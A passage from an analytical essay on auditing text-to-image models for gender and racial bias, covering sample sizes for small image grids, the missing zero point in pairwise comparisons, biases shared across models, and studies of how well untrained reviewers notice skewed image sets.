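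The skill extends beyond faces. In *Sex ratios in vocal ensembles affect perceptions of threat and belonging*, listeners estimated a group's mix of men and women from voices, and did almost as well when a second task distracted them.

People seem to do less well when they have to compare two groups. Phillips, Slepian and Hughes (2018), in *Perceiving Groups*, showed students a grid of four computer-generated faces for two seconds, then a second grid, and asked whether the second was more or less diverse. In each experiment, 30 students made 100 such judgements. They were right about 64% of the time for race and 60.5% for gender, where guessing would give 50%. Larger differences were easier to detect. When the first grid appeared for only a fifth of a second, accuracy fell to 61% for race and 55% for gender. With greyscale pictures of equal brightness, it was 59% for race and 53% for gender.

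These faces varied continuously from feminine to masculine, so the task was harder than telling men from women in ordinary portraits. The students also judged diversity, which doesn't show an auditor which gender is underrepresented, because a set with seven men and one woman is as diverse in gender as a set with seven women and one man. They were told that diversity meant how different the people in a group were from one another, but they may not have kept to that definition. They did better when the second group was more masculine, and Phillips and colleagues suggest that some people may think of women as more "diverse". It is therefore safer for an auditor to ask which set has fewer women.

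Reviewers usually have longer than half a second, so they can count the women in a set of eight images. They will therefore probably judge the gender skew accurately in a small grid of doctors or nurses. Errors of perception matter more for qualities that are hard to count, such as skin tone, and for grids so large that reviewers won't bother to count.

### What chance does to eight pictures

Suppose a reviewer counts perfectly. Model B draws women 50% of the time and model C 25% of the time, and each produces eight pictures of doctors. If each picture is an independent draw, the chance that a model with a share $p$ of women produces exactly $k$ of them is

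$$P(k) = \binom{8}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{8-k}$$

where $\binom{8}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the eight pictures show women. Model B produces exactly four women 27% of the time, and model C exactly two 31% of the time. Adding up all the combinations in which B's count is higher gives 79%. The two sets tie 12% of the time, and in the remaining 9% the grid shows more women for model C, the wrong way round.

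Now suppose that both models draw women 50% of the time, so that there is no difference to find. Their sets still match exactly only 20% of the time. They differ by two or more women 45% of the time. A reviewer could ignore small differences, but would then miss real ones:

| Smallest difference the reviewer reports | Reported for two identical models (both 50%) | Reported the right way round for 50% and 25% | Reported the wrong way round for 50% and 25% |
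|---|---|---|---|
| 1 woman | 80% | 79% | 9% |
| 2 women | 45% | 61% | 3% |
| 3 women | 21% | 40% | 1% |
| 4 women | 8% | 21% | under 1% |

No row in the table is satisfactory. A reviewer who reports every difference of two or more women detects the real difference 61% of the time but reports a false one 45% of the time. Waiting for a difference of four reduces false reports to 8% but misses the real difference almost four times in five. The table already assumes a reviewer who never miscounts, so better eyesight or more training would not prevent these errors with a small grid.

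The example used so far is weak evidence that the models differ. Model A's set had one woman and model B's had four. Shuffling all sixteen pictures and dealing them into two sets of eight would split the five women at least that unevenly 28% of the time. Two identical models could easily have produced this contrast, even though it looks striking on the screen.

Adding models makes false differences more likely, because reviewers naturally look at the extremes. A grid of 32 pictures, the size of MIRAGE's, could hold eight from each of four models. If the four models are identical and draw women half the time, the sets with the most and fewest women will differ by at least three women 59% of the time, and by at least four 29% of the time. With only two such models, those figures are 21% and 8%.

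### How many pictures would be enough

The remedy is more pictures. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between models B and C, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_B(1-p_B) + p_C(1-p_C)}\right)^2}{(p_B - p_C)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares, here 0.375. The result is 57.6, so about 58 pictures per model, or 116 in all. A stricter test with a correction for small counts would need about 66 per model.

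The number of pictures needed depends heavily on how different the models are. In Choi and colleagues' study, 78.3% of DALL-E 3's critical-care doctors were women, against 19.7% of Stable Diffusion's. By the same formula, about 11 pictures from each model would usually reveal a gap that large. Midjourney's figure was 9.3%, and telling it apart from Stable Diffusion would take about 179 pictures from each. A small grid can therefore catch enormous differences, but an auditor who sees no difference in it has learned little about whether a moderate one exists.

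Comparing one model with a fixed standard takes far fewer pictures. If the auditor wants to know whether model C departs from a standard of 50%, the calculation is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}\right)^2}{0.25^2} \approx 28.9$$

so 29 pictures are enough, a quarter of the 116 that the comparison between models requires. A second model brings its own sampling error, whereas an agreed standard has none. This is another point in favour of giving reviewers a benchmark.

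Adding reviewers doesn't make up for having too few pictures if they all look at the same grid. Twenty people may correctly agree that model C's set has fewer women, but they will all be misled about the model if that set was unrepresentative by chance. The auditor can avoid this by generating fresh pictures for each reviewer. If eight reviewers each count the women in their own eight pictures per model, they cover 64 pictures from each model, more than the 58 required. If reviewers only say which set has more women, and guess when there is a tie, each is right about 85% of the time, and the audit needs about 15 reviewers.

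Once a grid has dozens of pictures per model, reviewers will probably stop counting and rely on their overall impression, which is prone to the errors that Goodale and Phillips and colleagues found. If people can label a quality reliably, it makes more sense to have someone label each picture and count the labels, as Hartley and Fisher did with their 1,200 doctors. The reviewers can then spend their time judging whether the totals matter.

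### Who wears the stethoscope

Many biases are associations. For example, Hartley and Fisher noticed make-up and jewellery on female doctors. Judging such a bias means comparing the images of women with the images of men, and each group is only part of the set.

Suppose a model draws a stethoscope on 75% of its male doctors and 50% of its female ones. The gap is 25 percentage points, the same as between models B and C, so an auditor needs about 58 men and 58 women to detect it. If half the doctors are women, that takes 116 images from this model. If a quarter are women, it takes about 148, because extra men only partly make up for the shortage of women. If one in eight is a woman, it takes about 250. The fewer women a model draws, the more images an auditor needs to detect a difference in how it portrays them, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing about how model A portrays women from the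 single one it drew.

Comparing the association between sex and stethoscopes across two models takes even more pictures. Suppose a second model gives stethoscopes to 75% of the women and 75% of the men, and half of each model's doctors are women. The auditor has to estimate the gap between the sexes in each model and then the difference between the two gaps. The variances of all four percentages add up, so with the same power and test as before, the audit needs about 204 pictures from each model, three and a half times as many as for a difference in the share of women.

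Reviewers who can remark on anything also have many possible associations to notice. For example, a set of images might show four women and four men, who each have a 50% chance of having each of ten features, such as glasses, smiles and white coats, independent of sex and the other features. For any one feature, the number of women who have it differs from the number of men by three or more only 7% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the ten shows such a gap is $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52%. A reviewer who remarks that all four women wear glasses and only one man does may therefore have noticed either a real skew in the model's output or a coincidence.

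Ensemble perception probably won't help reviewers much with associations. Goodale notes that the quick summary often comes at the expense of detail about the individual members, and reviewers need that detail to spot an association. Someone could see at a glance that half the doctors are women and half wear stethoscopes without knowing whether they are the same half. An auditor could make this easier by sorting one model's pictures, with the women in the top rows and the men below, so that reviewers compare two groups instead of tracking two features across a mixed set. Sorting does not reduce the number of pictures required, but it lets reviewers compare men and women from the same source, as the large table did in the pay experiments.

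## Biases that every model shares

The third premise of the argument for showing models together is that the models differ. If two models do differ, reviewers can find the difference with enough pictures. But if all four models on the screen draw chief executives as men, reviewers will see four sets of pictures that look alike.

### Why comparisons have no zero point

A scale built from choices, as mentioned earlier, has no zero point. If we add the same amount of skew, $c$, to every model, Bradley and Terry's formula for the probability of picking A over B becomes

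$$\frac{e^{(\mu_A+c)/s}}{e^{(\mu_A+c)/s}+e^{(\mu_B+c)/s}}=\frac{e^{c/s}\,e^{\mu_A/s}}{e^{c/s}\left(e^{\mu_A/s}+e^{\mu_B/s}\right)}=\frac{e^{\mu_A/s}}{e^{\mu_A/s}+e^{\mu_B/s}}$$

which is what it was before. In Thurstone's formula $c$ drops out too, because $(\mu_A+c)-(\mu_B+c)=\mu_A-\mu_B$. If the choices are independent, the probability of a whole audit's answers is a product of terms like these, so it doesn't change either. Four fair models and four equally unfair ones would produce any given pattern of choices with the same probability, and no statistical method could tell the two cases apart, even with a million reviewers.

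*Paired Comparison Sentiment Scores* (2018) uses comparisons to measure how positive or negative words are. It has the same problem, because comparisons alone can't determine where zero is. It therefore classifies the words separately as positive or negative, then places zero so that the scores agree with the classification.

Asking which set is more *biased*, instead of which has fewer women, does not get round this. A reviewer with a standard $r$ in mind would compare the two models' distances from it. But if both models show fewer women than $r$, then

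$$|p_A-r|-|p_B-r|=(r-p_A)-(r-p_B)=p_B-p_A$$

and the standard has dropped out again. Given two models that show 8% and 12% women, a reviewer who thinks 15% would be right makes the same choice as one who thinks 50% would be. Choices reveal something about the standard only when the models lie on opposite sides of it.

### Four models and hardly any women

Suppose four models show women in 8%, 9%, 11% and 12% of their pictures of chief executives. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) gives women's share of American chief executives as 31%. If a reviewer sees eight pictures from each model, then about half the time no two models will differ by more than one woman. A reviewer who counts perfectly and guesses when there is a tie will pick the 8% model over the 12% model as the one with fewer women only 60% of the time. If those two models showed 48% and 52% women instead, the reviewer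 would pick the one with fewer women 56% of the time. From the choices alone, an auditor could hardly tell whether the models show almost all men or about as many women as men.

The sample-size formulas from earlier show how badly the effort is spent:

| What the auditor wants to detect | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| The 8% model differs from the 12% model | 881 from each |
| A model with 10% women falls short of 31% | 31 |
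| A model with 10% women falls short of 50% | 10 |

An auditor would need 1,762 pictures to find a four-point difference that hardly matters, and 31 to find the 21-point shortfall that does.

The display contains good evidence of the shared skew if reviewers count the women across all 32 pictures. They would find about three, whereas women's 31% share of the workforce would give about ten. Models that matched the workforce would produce three or fewer only about four times in a thousand. But reviewers have to think of counting across the whole display, and they need to know the workforce share.

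### How far current generators skew the same way

Earlier audits suggested that models share biases. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues, tested Stable Diffusion and other models on about 150 occupations. According to Gupta and Brown's summary, it found that men and white people dominated throughout. In *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), Black people appeared in 9% of Midjourney's job portraits, 5% of Stable Diffusion's and 2% of DALL·E 2's, but made up 12.6% of American workers. A reviewer who compared the three would have found Midjourney the best, although it also underrepresented Black people.

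Images from two newer models show how a side-by-side comparison can contain both a difference between models and a skew they share. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 1,600 photorealistic people with each of two commercial models, using four prompts that gave no hint of who the person should be, and labelled the faces with software.

| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
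|---|---|---|
| White, all prompts | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Women, all prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

With eight people from each model on the screen, reviewers would typically see seven or eight women from one model and two or three from the other, a difference they would easily notice. More than half the time, all sixteen people would be white. The gender skew also depends partly on the prompt's wording, since both models drew mostly women for "someone". The people labeled "white" also differed in skin tone, with GPT Image's lighter than Gemini's.

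Other audits also suggest that models resemble one another more in race and skin tone than in gender. For *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models draw emergencies such as fires and car accidents, then scored how far the people shown departed from an even split, which would score zero. Gender scores ranged from 9 to 45, but skin-tone scores only from 21 to 28. Dark-skinned people made up less than 7% of both the people in danger and the nearest bystanders. In *BAFIS*, a partial exception, all five models favoured white faces, but for English prompts the white share ran from 43% for DALL-E 3 to 91% for Playground v2.5. Reviewers could notice a gap that wide, but DALL-E 3 would look good by comparison whatever the right share is.

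How much models share a gender bias depends on the job. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 commercial models 75 prompts about people at work that mentioned no gender. For stereotypically male jobs, eleven of the models drew men in 88% to 100% of images. The other two, both Amazon's, drew men in 64% and 75%. An auditor who picked four of the 13 models at random would have a 46% chance of missing both Amazon models. For jobs with no stereotype, the models ranged from 40% to 96% men. Side-by-side display would therefore reveal most about jobs with no stereotype and least about those with the strongest.

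Whether a comparison reveals a bias can depend on which models it includes. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 images per job. For a chief executive, three of the models drew men in 100%, 100% and 98% of images. The fourth, DALL-E 3, drew men in 22%, apparently because OpenAI's system rewrote the prompts to add a gender and an ethnicity. Comparing only the first three would have shown almost no difference, while adding DALL-E 3 would have made the skew obvious. The five models in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* varied more, with women making up 0%, 0%, 50%, 56% and 70% of chief executives, but each figure comes from only about ten images.

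Related models are a poor choice for a panel because they can share the same biases. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from version 1.5 and 77.3% of those from version 2.1. The difference was not detectable, but in both versions the proportion of women was about 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Women are 48% of American scientists but made up 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version.

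The overlap extends beyond jobs. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, wrote prompts for 4,705 scenes, each linked to a known stereotype, and kept the 1,831 where one model, Qwen-Image, leaned towards the stereotype. An AI judge scored the images from 0 to 5 for stereotyping. On the scenes they kept, all four models tested averaged between 3.2 and 3.5. The selection partly explains these scores. But Stable Diffusion 3 was not used to select the scenes, and its average still rose from 1.86 on all the scenes to 3.15 on those kept. If the two models' stereotypes were unrelated, choosing scenes by Qwen-Image's output would not have raised Stable Diffusion 3's score.

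The largest of these audits, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined attractiveness, which few reviewers would think to check, in 51,300 faces from 27 generators. In every generator, faces from prompts for white people scored as more attractive on both main automated measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. Because every generator shares this ordering, a reviewer comparing any two would not see it as a difference between them, though they might still notice it within either one.

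The third premise therefore often holds for gender, especially when a panel includes a model whose developer has intervened. It holds less often for race. An auditor who finds no difference between models cannot conclude that they are fair.

### A fair-looking model beside a worse one

Differences between models can mislead reviewers too. A model that shows 25% women may look unfair alone but reasonable beside one that shows 5%. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which people judge something as less like the item beside it than they would if they saw it alone.

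Suppose the standard is 50%, so the first model is 25 points short and its neighbour 45. Let reviewers exaggerate the difference, judging each model's shortfall $b$ as

$$\tilde b = b + k\,(b - b_{\text{neighbour}})$$

where $k$ is the strength of the contrast. If $k$ is 0.5, the first model seems to be $25 + 0.5 \times (25-45) = 15$ points short and its neighbour 55. The apparent gap between them has doubled from 20 points to 40, so reviewers will agree more readily about which is worse. But someone who reports any shortfall above 20 points would have reported the first model alone and now lets it pass. Contrast can make people better at telling that models differ while making them worse at telling that a model is biased.

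Alvero and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment in which 570 Americans rated job applicants. Some profiles carried ordinary photographs for some participants and AI-generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness, for others. Everyone also rated twelve real applicants whose profiles were the same for all participants. People who saw the AI faces put 72.5% of these twelve through to an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the twelve 0.15 points less hireable and 0.17 points less trustworthy. Slightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

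The researchers don't settle on a cause, because the AI faces differed from the photographs in polish and demographic mix as well as attractiveness. They cite classic experiments, by Kenrick and Gutierres among others, in which seeing very attractive people lowered people's ratings of the next face. None of this work tested how people judge skew in a set of images, and people saw the faces one after another, not side by side. Contrast effects don't always occur. In Song and colleagues' study, translation scores barely changed when the neighbouring translation did. These effects seem more likely when people have no firm standard, such as for what share of the people in a set of images should be women.

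If four similar models each generate a set of images of chief executives, and the sets contain between zero and two women, reviewers who see them together may take that as the normal range. The set with two women will then look like the best that could be expected.

### Which differences people notice

According to Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman's theory of structural alignment, people compare two things by first matching up their parts and then looking for differences between the matched parts. A car has four wheels and a motorcycle has two, which is an alignable difference because both have wheels. A car has a boot but a motorcycle has nothing corresponding to it, which is a nonalignable difference. People notice alignable differences more readily. In an experiment published in 1994, Gentner and Markman gave people a limited time to name one difference for as many word pairs as possible.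 People named more differences for similar pairs, such as hotel and motel, than for dissimilar pairs, such as magazine and kitten, which have few parts to match. Markman and Douglas Medin later found that people who chose between video games mostly justified their choice by alignable differences.

Nobody seems to have tested the theory on sets of generated images, but it makes fairly definite predictions about them:

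| Bias | What reviewers see side by side | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One model draws fewer women | Both sets have people with a gender | Reviewers notice it |
| One model puts a mop behind its Black doctors | An object with no counterpart in the other set | Reviewers may miss it |
| Both models put make-up only on women | No difference between the sets | The display hides it |
| Neither model ever draws a wheelchair user | No difference between the sets | The display hides it |

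The mop is the worrying case because it might be the most demeaning thing on the screen, and matching one model's doctors with the other's draws attention away from it. A reviewer looking at that model alone could well spot it. The make-up is noticeable only to someone who compares men with women within each model, and side-by-side display encourages reviewers to compare the models with each other instead.

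Style strongly attracts reviewers' attention because it is alignable, meaning that every portrait has lighting, colours and a background to compare with its neighbour's. If one model's pictures are all glossy and the other's are all grainy, reviewers can see the difference in a single pair, but they need many pictures to see a difference in the share of women. The gap between 50% and 25% women is about 0.53 standard deviations for a single picture, and a difference in style could easily be several times that. Adding pictures makes both differences clearer in the same proportion, so style remains easier to notice. Reviewers may form an impression of each model's "personality" but have little to report about bias.

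Auditors could remove the style, for example by cropping to faces and converting everything to greyscale, but this would also remove much of the evidence about skin tone, make-up and setting. Asking a specific question, such as which set has fewer women, is an easier way to direct their attention, but it works only for biases they have already thought of.

### Supplying the missing standard

Comparisons between models show only how the models differ from each other, so the auditor has to add a zero point. One method is to include a reference panel, a set of pictures whose known mix matches the standard, such as 31 women among 100 chief executives. If the panel's skew is set to zero, each comparison with it measures how far a model is from the standard. Alvero and colleagues used 89,435 photographs of real people in this way. For all 23 generators with enough ratings, human raters found the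 generated faces more attractive than the photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. On the two main measures, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations in the generated images but only 0.23 and 0.38 in the photographs, so bias in the measures themselves could not explain the whole gap in the generated images.

The weakness is that the result depends largely on the choice of panel. Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with 14,917 photographs of professional fashion models, who scored higher for attractiveness on average. The same generators therefore made people too attractive compared with one panel but not attractive enough compared with the other. Photographs also differ from generated images in style, which could distract reviewers.

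An auditor could avoid the difference in style by building the panel from a model's own pictures. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a system that could do this. It splits a prompt such as "a doctor" into versions that name a group, then generates pictures from each version in proportions the user chooses. But models don't always draw the group a prompt names, so somebody would have to check the panel by hand. Dai and colleagues found that in the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed only 54% of requests that went against the stereotype, compared with 97% of those that agreed with it. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image they sampled.

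A simpler option is to tell reviewers the expected share, which gives them much of the range information that a second model would. They may still judge by their own standard, as Hsee and Li's participants did. A benchmark can also depend heavily on which jobs are grouped together. Gupta and Brown needed women's share of "cleaners", but American statistics list janitors (about 29% women) separately from maids and housekeepers (about 89%). They used a weighted average of 46%, with a warning. Their 48% for scientists similarly combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%).

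The auditor can instead choose models that differ, as DALL-E 3 differed from the other three on chief executives. But to know which models differ, someone must already have measured the skew the audit is meant to discover. For some biases, no suitable model may exist. None of the 27 generators that Alvero and colleagues tested reversed the racial ordering on the main measures. Variety also encourages reviewers to treat the middle of the panel as neutral. If three models show women in 5%, 25% and 45% of images, the one at 25% may look like a sensible compromise.

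Finally, reviewers can give a rating as well as a choice, as when Zhao and colleagues used scores to anchor preferences. *BAFIS* has a minimal version. Reviewers can answer "Both are bad" instead of choosing a model, which is a judgement against a standard. But its Elo ratings use only wins, losses and draws, so they don't show how often reviewers condemned both models. Full ratings bring back the problem of leniency. It cancels when an auditor subtracts one model's score from another's, but not when the auditor asks how far a score is from zero:

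$$\bar Y_A = \mu_A + \bar L + \bar e_A$$

The reviewers' average leniency, $\bar L$, shifts the zero point equally for every model. Adding reviewers from the same population makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the shift. To limit contrast effects, reviewers should rate the first model before they see the second.

Auditors can also make one model's skew visible without comparing it to another model. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) aligns many faces generated from the same prompt and combines them into a single portrait by taking the median of each pixel, so viewers can see the model's typical "doctor" or "felon". In a study with 291 people, the portraits conveyed biases as well as tables of data did and took significantly less time to view. However, the median hides proportions, so a model that draws 70% men might yield much the same male face as one that draws 100%.

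### Whose standard?

With all these remedies, the auditor still has to choose the standard, and that choice can change the verdict, as it did for the doctors in Choi and colleagues' study. Similarly, in Contreras's audit, Imagen 4 Fast slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes compared with American labour data and slightly understated them compared with global data.

Better data would not settle what gender ratio a generator should draw, because people use the pictures for different purposes. Somebody illustrating a news story about today's chief executives has a reason to prefer the real workforce share. A teacher preparing a lesson on careers has a reason to prefer equal numbers, because the workforce share partly reflects who got the chance to do the job. Hammad and Sowah ask whether generators should match real statistics or a 50:50 ratio, and whether engineers, company leaders or the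 public should decide. An experiment can measure how many women a model draws and what reviewers think of it, but it cannot show which purpose matters more, whether reviewers compare generators side by side or rate them one at a time.

Nizam and Davis's system makes the choice explicit by having users pick a target, such as an even split, statistics for a country or the world, or their own proportions. The system records the target and its sources, and the auditor checks the pictures against the target. Nizam and Davis don't claim that any target is correct, and they accept that people may reasonably disagree. Declaring a target doesn't justify it, though it lets others challenge it.

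Auditors can sometimes reach a verdict without settling which standard is right. The four invented models show women as 8% to 12% of chief executives, which is too few whether the standard is 31% or 50%. An auditor can report the shortfall under both standards, and people who favor different standards can agree on the verdict. They would disagree about a model that showed 40% women, because that is too many by the first standard and too few by the second.

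## What reviewers without training notice

The argument for showing models together also depends on reviewers recognising a difference between models as bias. Even if the models differ, the grid holds enough pictures to show the difference, and the auditor has settled on a standard, an untrained reviewer still has to conclude that something is wrong with one of the models.

### A contrast in plain view

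In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar tested whether people draw that kind of conclusion from a set of faces. They made 12 versions of a prototype that reads emotions from faces and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw pictures from the system's training data, the labelled examples it learns from. In the first experiment, the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. In the second, some participants saw only white faces, both happy and unhappy. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white, all Black, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

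Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which researchers asked participants whether an AI system treated every racial group equally. Most participants across the experiments said they had noticed no bias. In the third, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Sundar, one of the researchers, was surprised that people missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face".

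Participants saw the happy and unhappy faces together, so they had the comparison that people looking for discrimination often lack. Showing reviewers a model's images of doctors beside its images of nurses would give them a similar comparison, but this result suggests that many of them would still not call the model biased.

Participants may have seen more than they reported, though. The question was about how the system treated people, and a participant could notice that all the unhappy faces were Black without realising that this would affect what the system learned. An auditor who relied on open-ended reports would miss the bias either way. Asking which category had more Black faces would probably have produced better answers, but only someone who already suspected the problem would think to ask that.

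People did notice when a version of the system misread Black people's expressions but read white people's correctly. They judged it by these mistakes and ignored the training pictures. Everyone would agree that a smiling face labeled "sad" is a mistake, but a set of eight doctors with seven men contains no mistake of that kind. People seem to take a model's output, which includes generated pictures, more seriously than its training data. But the fault in these pictures is in their proportions, as it was in the training data that most participants accepted.

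*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an earlier experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in training data were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. The two results may be compatible, because a set of happy white faces and unhappy Black faces still includes both races. People tend to register only the overall mix at a glance, so they could take such a set for a diverse one.

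### Better detection or a lower threshold

If reviewers report bias more often when they see two models together, the reason could be higher sensitivity or only a lower response criterion, as with the large pay table. The invented example below starts with a reviewer who has a $d'$ of 1 and a criterion of 1. The last column assumes that half of all sets are biased.

| | Biased sets reported | Unbiased sets reported | Share of reports that are right |
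|---|---|---|---|
| One model on display | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| Two models, better detection ($d'$ rises to 1.5) | 69% | 16% | 81% |
| Two models, lower threshold (criterion falls to 0.5) | 69% | 31% | 69% |

An auditor who tested the display only on models known to be biased would see the same rise, from 50% to 69%, whether reviewers had become better at detecting bias or only more suspicious. Users' impressions that a tool such as MIRAGE helped them find bias can't show which happened either, since people who had only become more suspicious might feel the same.

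Jakob and colleagues separated the two explanations in five studies of pay decisions, with about 1,700 participants. Participants first practised using three performance scores to predict who would get a pay rise, until they got 18 of 20 consecutive predictions right. They then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each shown with the employee's name and portrait, and flagged those that might be biased. In the first study, the panel refused pay rises to half of the deserving women and gave them to half of the undeserving men. The researchers' estimates imply that these participants flagged about 75% of the unjust decisions and 16% of the just ones.

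Participants were more willing to suspect a refusal, which harms the employee, than a pay rise. In the third study, with 487 participants, the criterion for flagging a decision was 0.41 lower for refusals, while sensitivity was only 0.07 higher. Participants flagged about 82% of unjust refusals and 68% of unjust rises, but also 20% of just refusals and 11% of just rises. Someone who looked only at the unjust decisions would wrongly conclude that harm makes people much better at detecting discrimination.

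In the fifth study, other participants decided on the pay rises themselves and tended to grant them in doubtful cases. People therefore seem to be more suspicious of refusals mainly because they have a generous standard for who deserves a rise, and less because of how they explain an unfair decision. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks half of all doctors in pictures should be women would flag many sets that meet an auditor's standard of 27% women.

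Stereotypes about victims also changed the criterion. Participants flagged a decision more readily if it refused a woman or rewarded a man than if it refused a man or rewarded a woman, though the shift was only about 0.1 in the first study. The shift was even smaller, but still present, when the panel made the same errors equally often for men and women. These stereotypes had no detectable effect on sensitivity. Afterwards, participants rated the even-handed panel 2.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 meant no gender bias and higher numbers meant bias against women.

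The fourth study is the most relevant to skews in sets. The panel assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, and participants looked for wrong placements. All the wrongly placed women went to one department and all the wrongly placed men to the other, so the errors were as closely tied to gender as before. Participants found individual errors more easily than in the pay studies, with a $d'$ of about 2.2, but they hardly noticed the pattern. They rated the panel's gender bias at 2.18, compared with 3.01 among people who had seen the same pattern in pay decisions. Jakob and colleagues suggest that a familiar stereotype draws people's attention to a pattern, which helps them learn it.

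If reviewers of generated images behave the same way, they will probably notice a shortage of women among doctors, because they have heard of that problem. They are more likely to miss an unfamiliar skew, such as the difference in attractiveness that Alvero and colleagues measured, even if they judge each picture well. However, the participants saw the decisions one at a time, and they might have noticed more if all the placements had been on one page, as students did with the large table of salaries.

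Men had slightly higher sensitivity than women in every study. This was unexpected, because women have met gender discrimination more often and might have been better at recognising it. The researchers hesitate to call this a real difference between the sexes, partly because women abandoned the first study more often than men (39.5% against 23.8%), so the people who finished may not have been comparable. Women had a slightly lower criterion in the combined results of the first three studies, which means they were somewhat readier to flag a decision.

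These participants had a clear rule to apply, which reviewers in a bias audit often lack, and both they and the employees in the portraits were all white, so the numbers may not carry over to image audits. The method could, though. An auditor can randomly split one balanced model's pictures into two sets, present them as the work of two models, and count any report that either "model" is biased as a false alarm.

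A lower threshold is sometimes reasonable. Jakob and colleagues told participants that the company would examine the flagged decisions more closely. In that situation, a false alarm takes up some time, while a miss may never be discovered. A lower threshold matters more if the auditor publishes the number of reports as a measure of each model's bias.

### When a skewed set looks normal

Stereotypes about what people are like can make a skewed set of images look normal, even though stereotypes about who suffers discrimination can make people suspicious. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018) studied the first kind in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, with about 280 people from Britain, the United States and India. Participants saw grids of nine images and guessed what words described each grid. They learned only afterwards that the images came from a search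 engine and what the searches had been. They then rated each set of results from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective), and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or below as "not objective".

| Search | People shown | Participants who called the results not objective |
|---|---|---|
| Hot air balloon | None in particular | 28 (10%) |
| Aggressive person | Mostly men | 59 (21%) |
| Anxious person | Mostly women | 60 (21%) |
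| Smart person | Mostly men | 70 (25%) |
| Warm person | Mostly women | 92 (33%) |

At least two-thirds of participants accepted each of the skewed grids. Some of those who objected may not have had gender in mind, since one in ten objected to images of hot air balloons.

Participants also completed a questionnaire on two forms of sexism, hostility towards women and a "benevolent" form that puts women in a positive but traditional role. Those who scored higher on benevolent sexism were less likely to object to the grids for "smart person" and "warm person". For "smart person", each extra point on the benevolent sexism scale was associated with about half the odds of objecting. People who guessed these two searches correctly also had higher sexism scores on average, which suggests that they saw a grid of men as a natural picture of "smart". Neither form of sexism predicted reactions to "aggressive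 person" or "anxious person", so sexism explains only part of why participants accepted the grids.

A second model that drew as many smart women as smart men could help here, because the first model's images would no longer look like the only natural ones. But a reviewer who finds the first set natural could just as well decide that the second set is odd. Skewed sets may also change the reviewer's standard. Otterbacher and colleagues cite a study by Kay and others in which people who saw gender-biased search results for a job gave skewed estimates of how many men and women do it. Someone who reviews dozens of sets of male chief executives might therefore come to expect fewer women.

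Untrained people can do much better when somebody summarises the pictures for them. In the user study for GLEaN, the method that blends many faces into one portrait, Ding and colleagues showed 291 Americans how Stable Diffusion XL pictured 40 kinds of people, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". About half saw the blended portraits, while the rest saw a table of the gender mix and average skin tone for each prompt. Participants then left that page and rated the skew in five broad categories it had not mentioned, such as white-collar and criminal roles.

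Both groups recognised that people in criminal and vulnerable roles had darker skin and those in white-collar roles lighter skin. They also saw a gender skew in at least four of the five categories. Average agreement that AI treats all groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale. Participants spent an average of 56 seconds viewing the portraits and 83 seconds viewing the table.

These participants noticed what most of Chen and colleagues' participants had missed. One likely reason is that each portrait or row summarised many images, so viewers did not have to work out the pattern themselves. Another is that the researchers asked specifically about gender and skin tone. They asked those questions before the second question about equal treatment, which may have caused some of the fall in agreement. Every participant saw output from a biased model, so the study does not show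 how many would have reported a skew in output from a fair one.

Republicans rated the patterns as more serious when they saw the portraits (3.90 out of 5) than when they saw the table (3.02), while Democrats and independents reacted similarly to both. The researchers found only two such subgroup differences in 114 tests, and chance would produce about one at their significance threshold, so this result needs to be replicated.

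All the images in the study came from one model. Participants could compare its images of judges with its images of prisoners, and they recognised the bias without seeing another model's versions.

### What a page of instruction changes

Instruction can help people recognise stereotypes in individual pictures. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 103 people imagined that they had to give a presentation about people with disabilities. They rated ten generated images, eight of which showed a stereotype, such as a disabled person as an object of pity or as a superhero. Before rating the same images again, some read a one-page guide with examples of four kinds of stereotype. Others got comments on each image from a language model, and the rest got both or neither.

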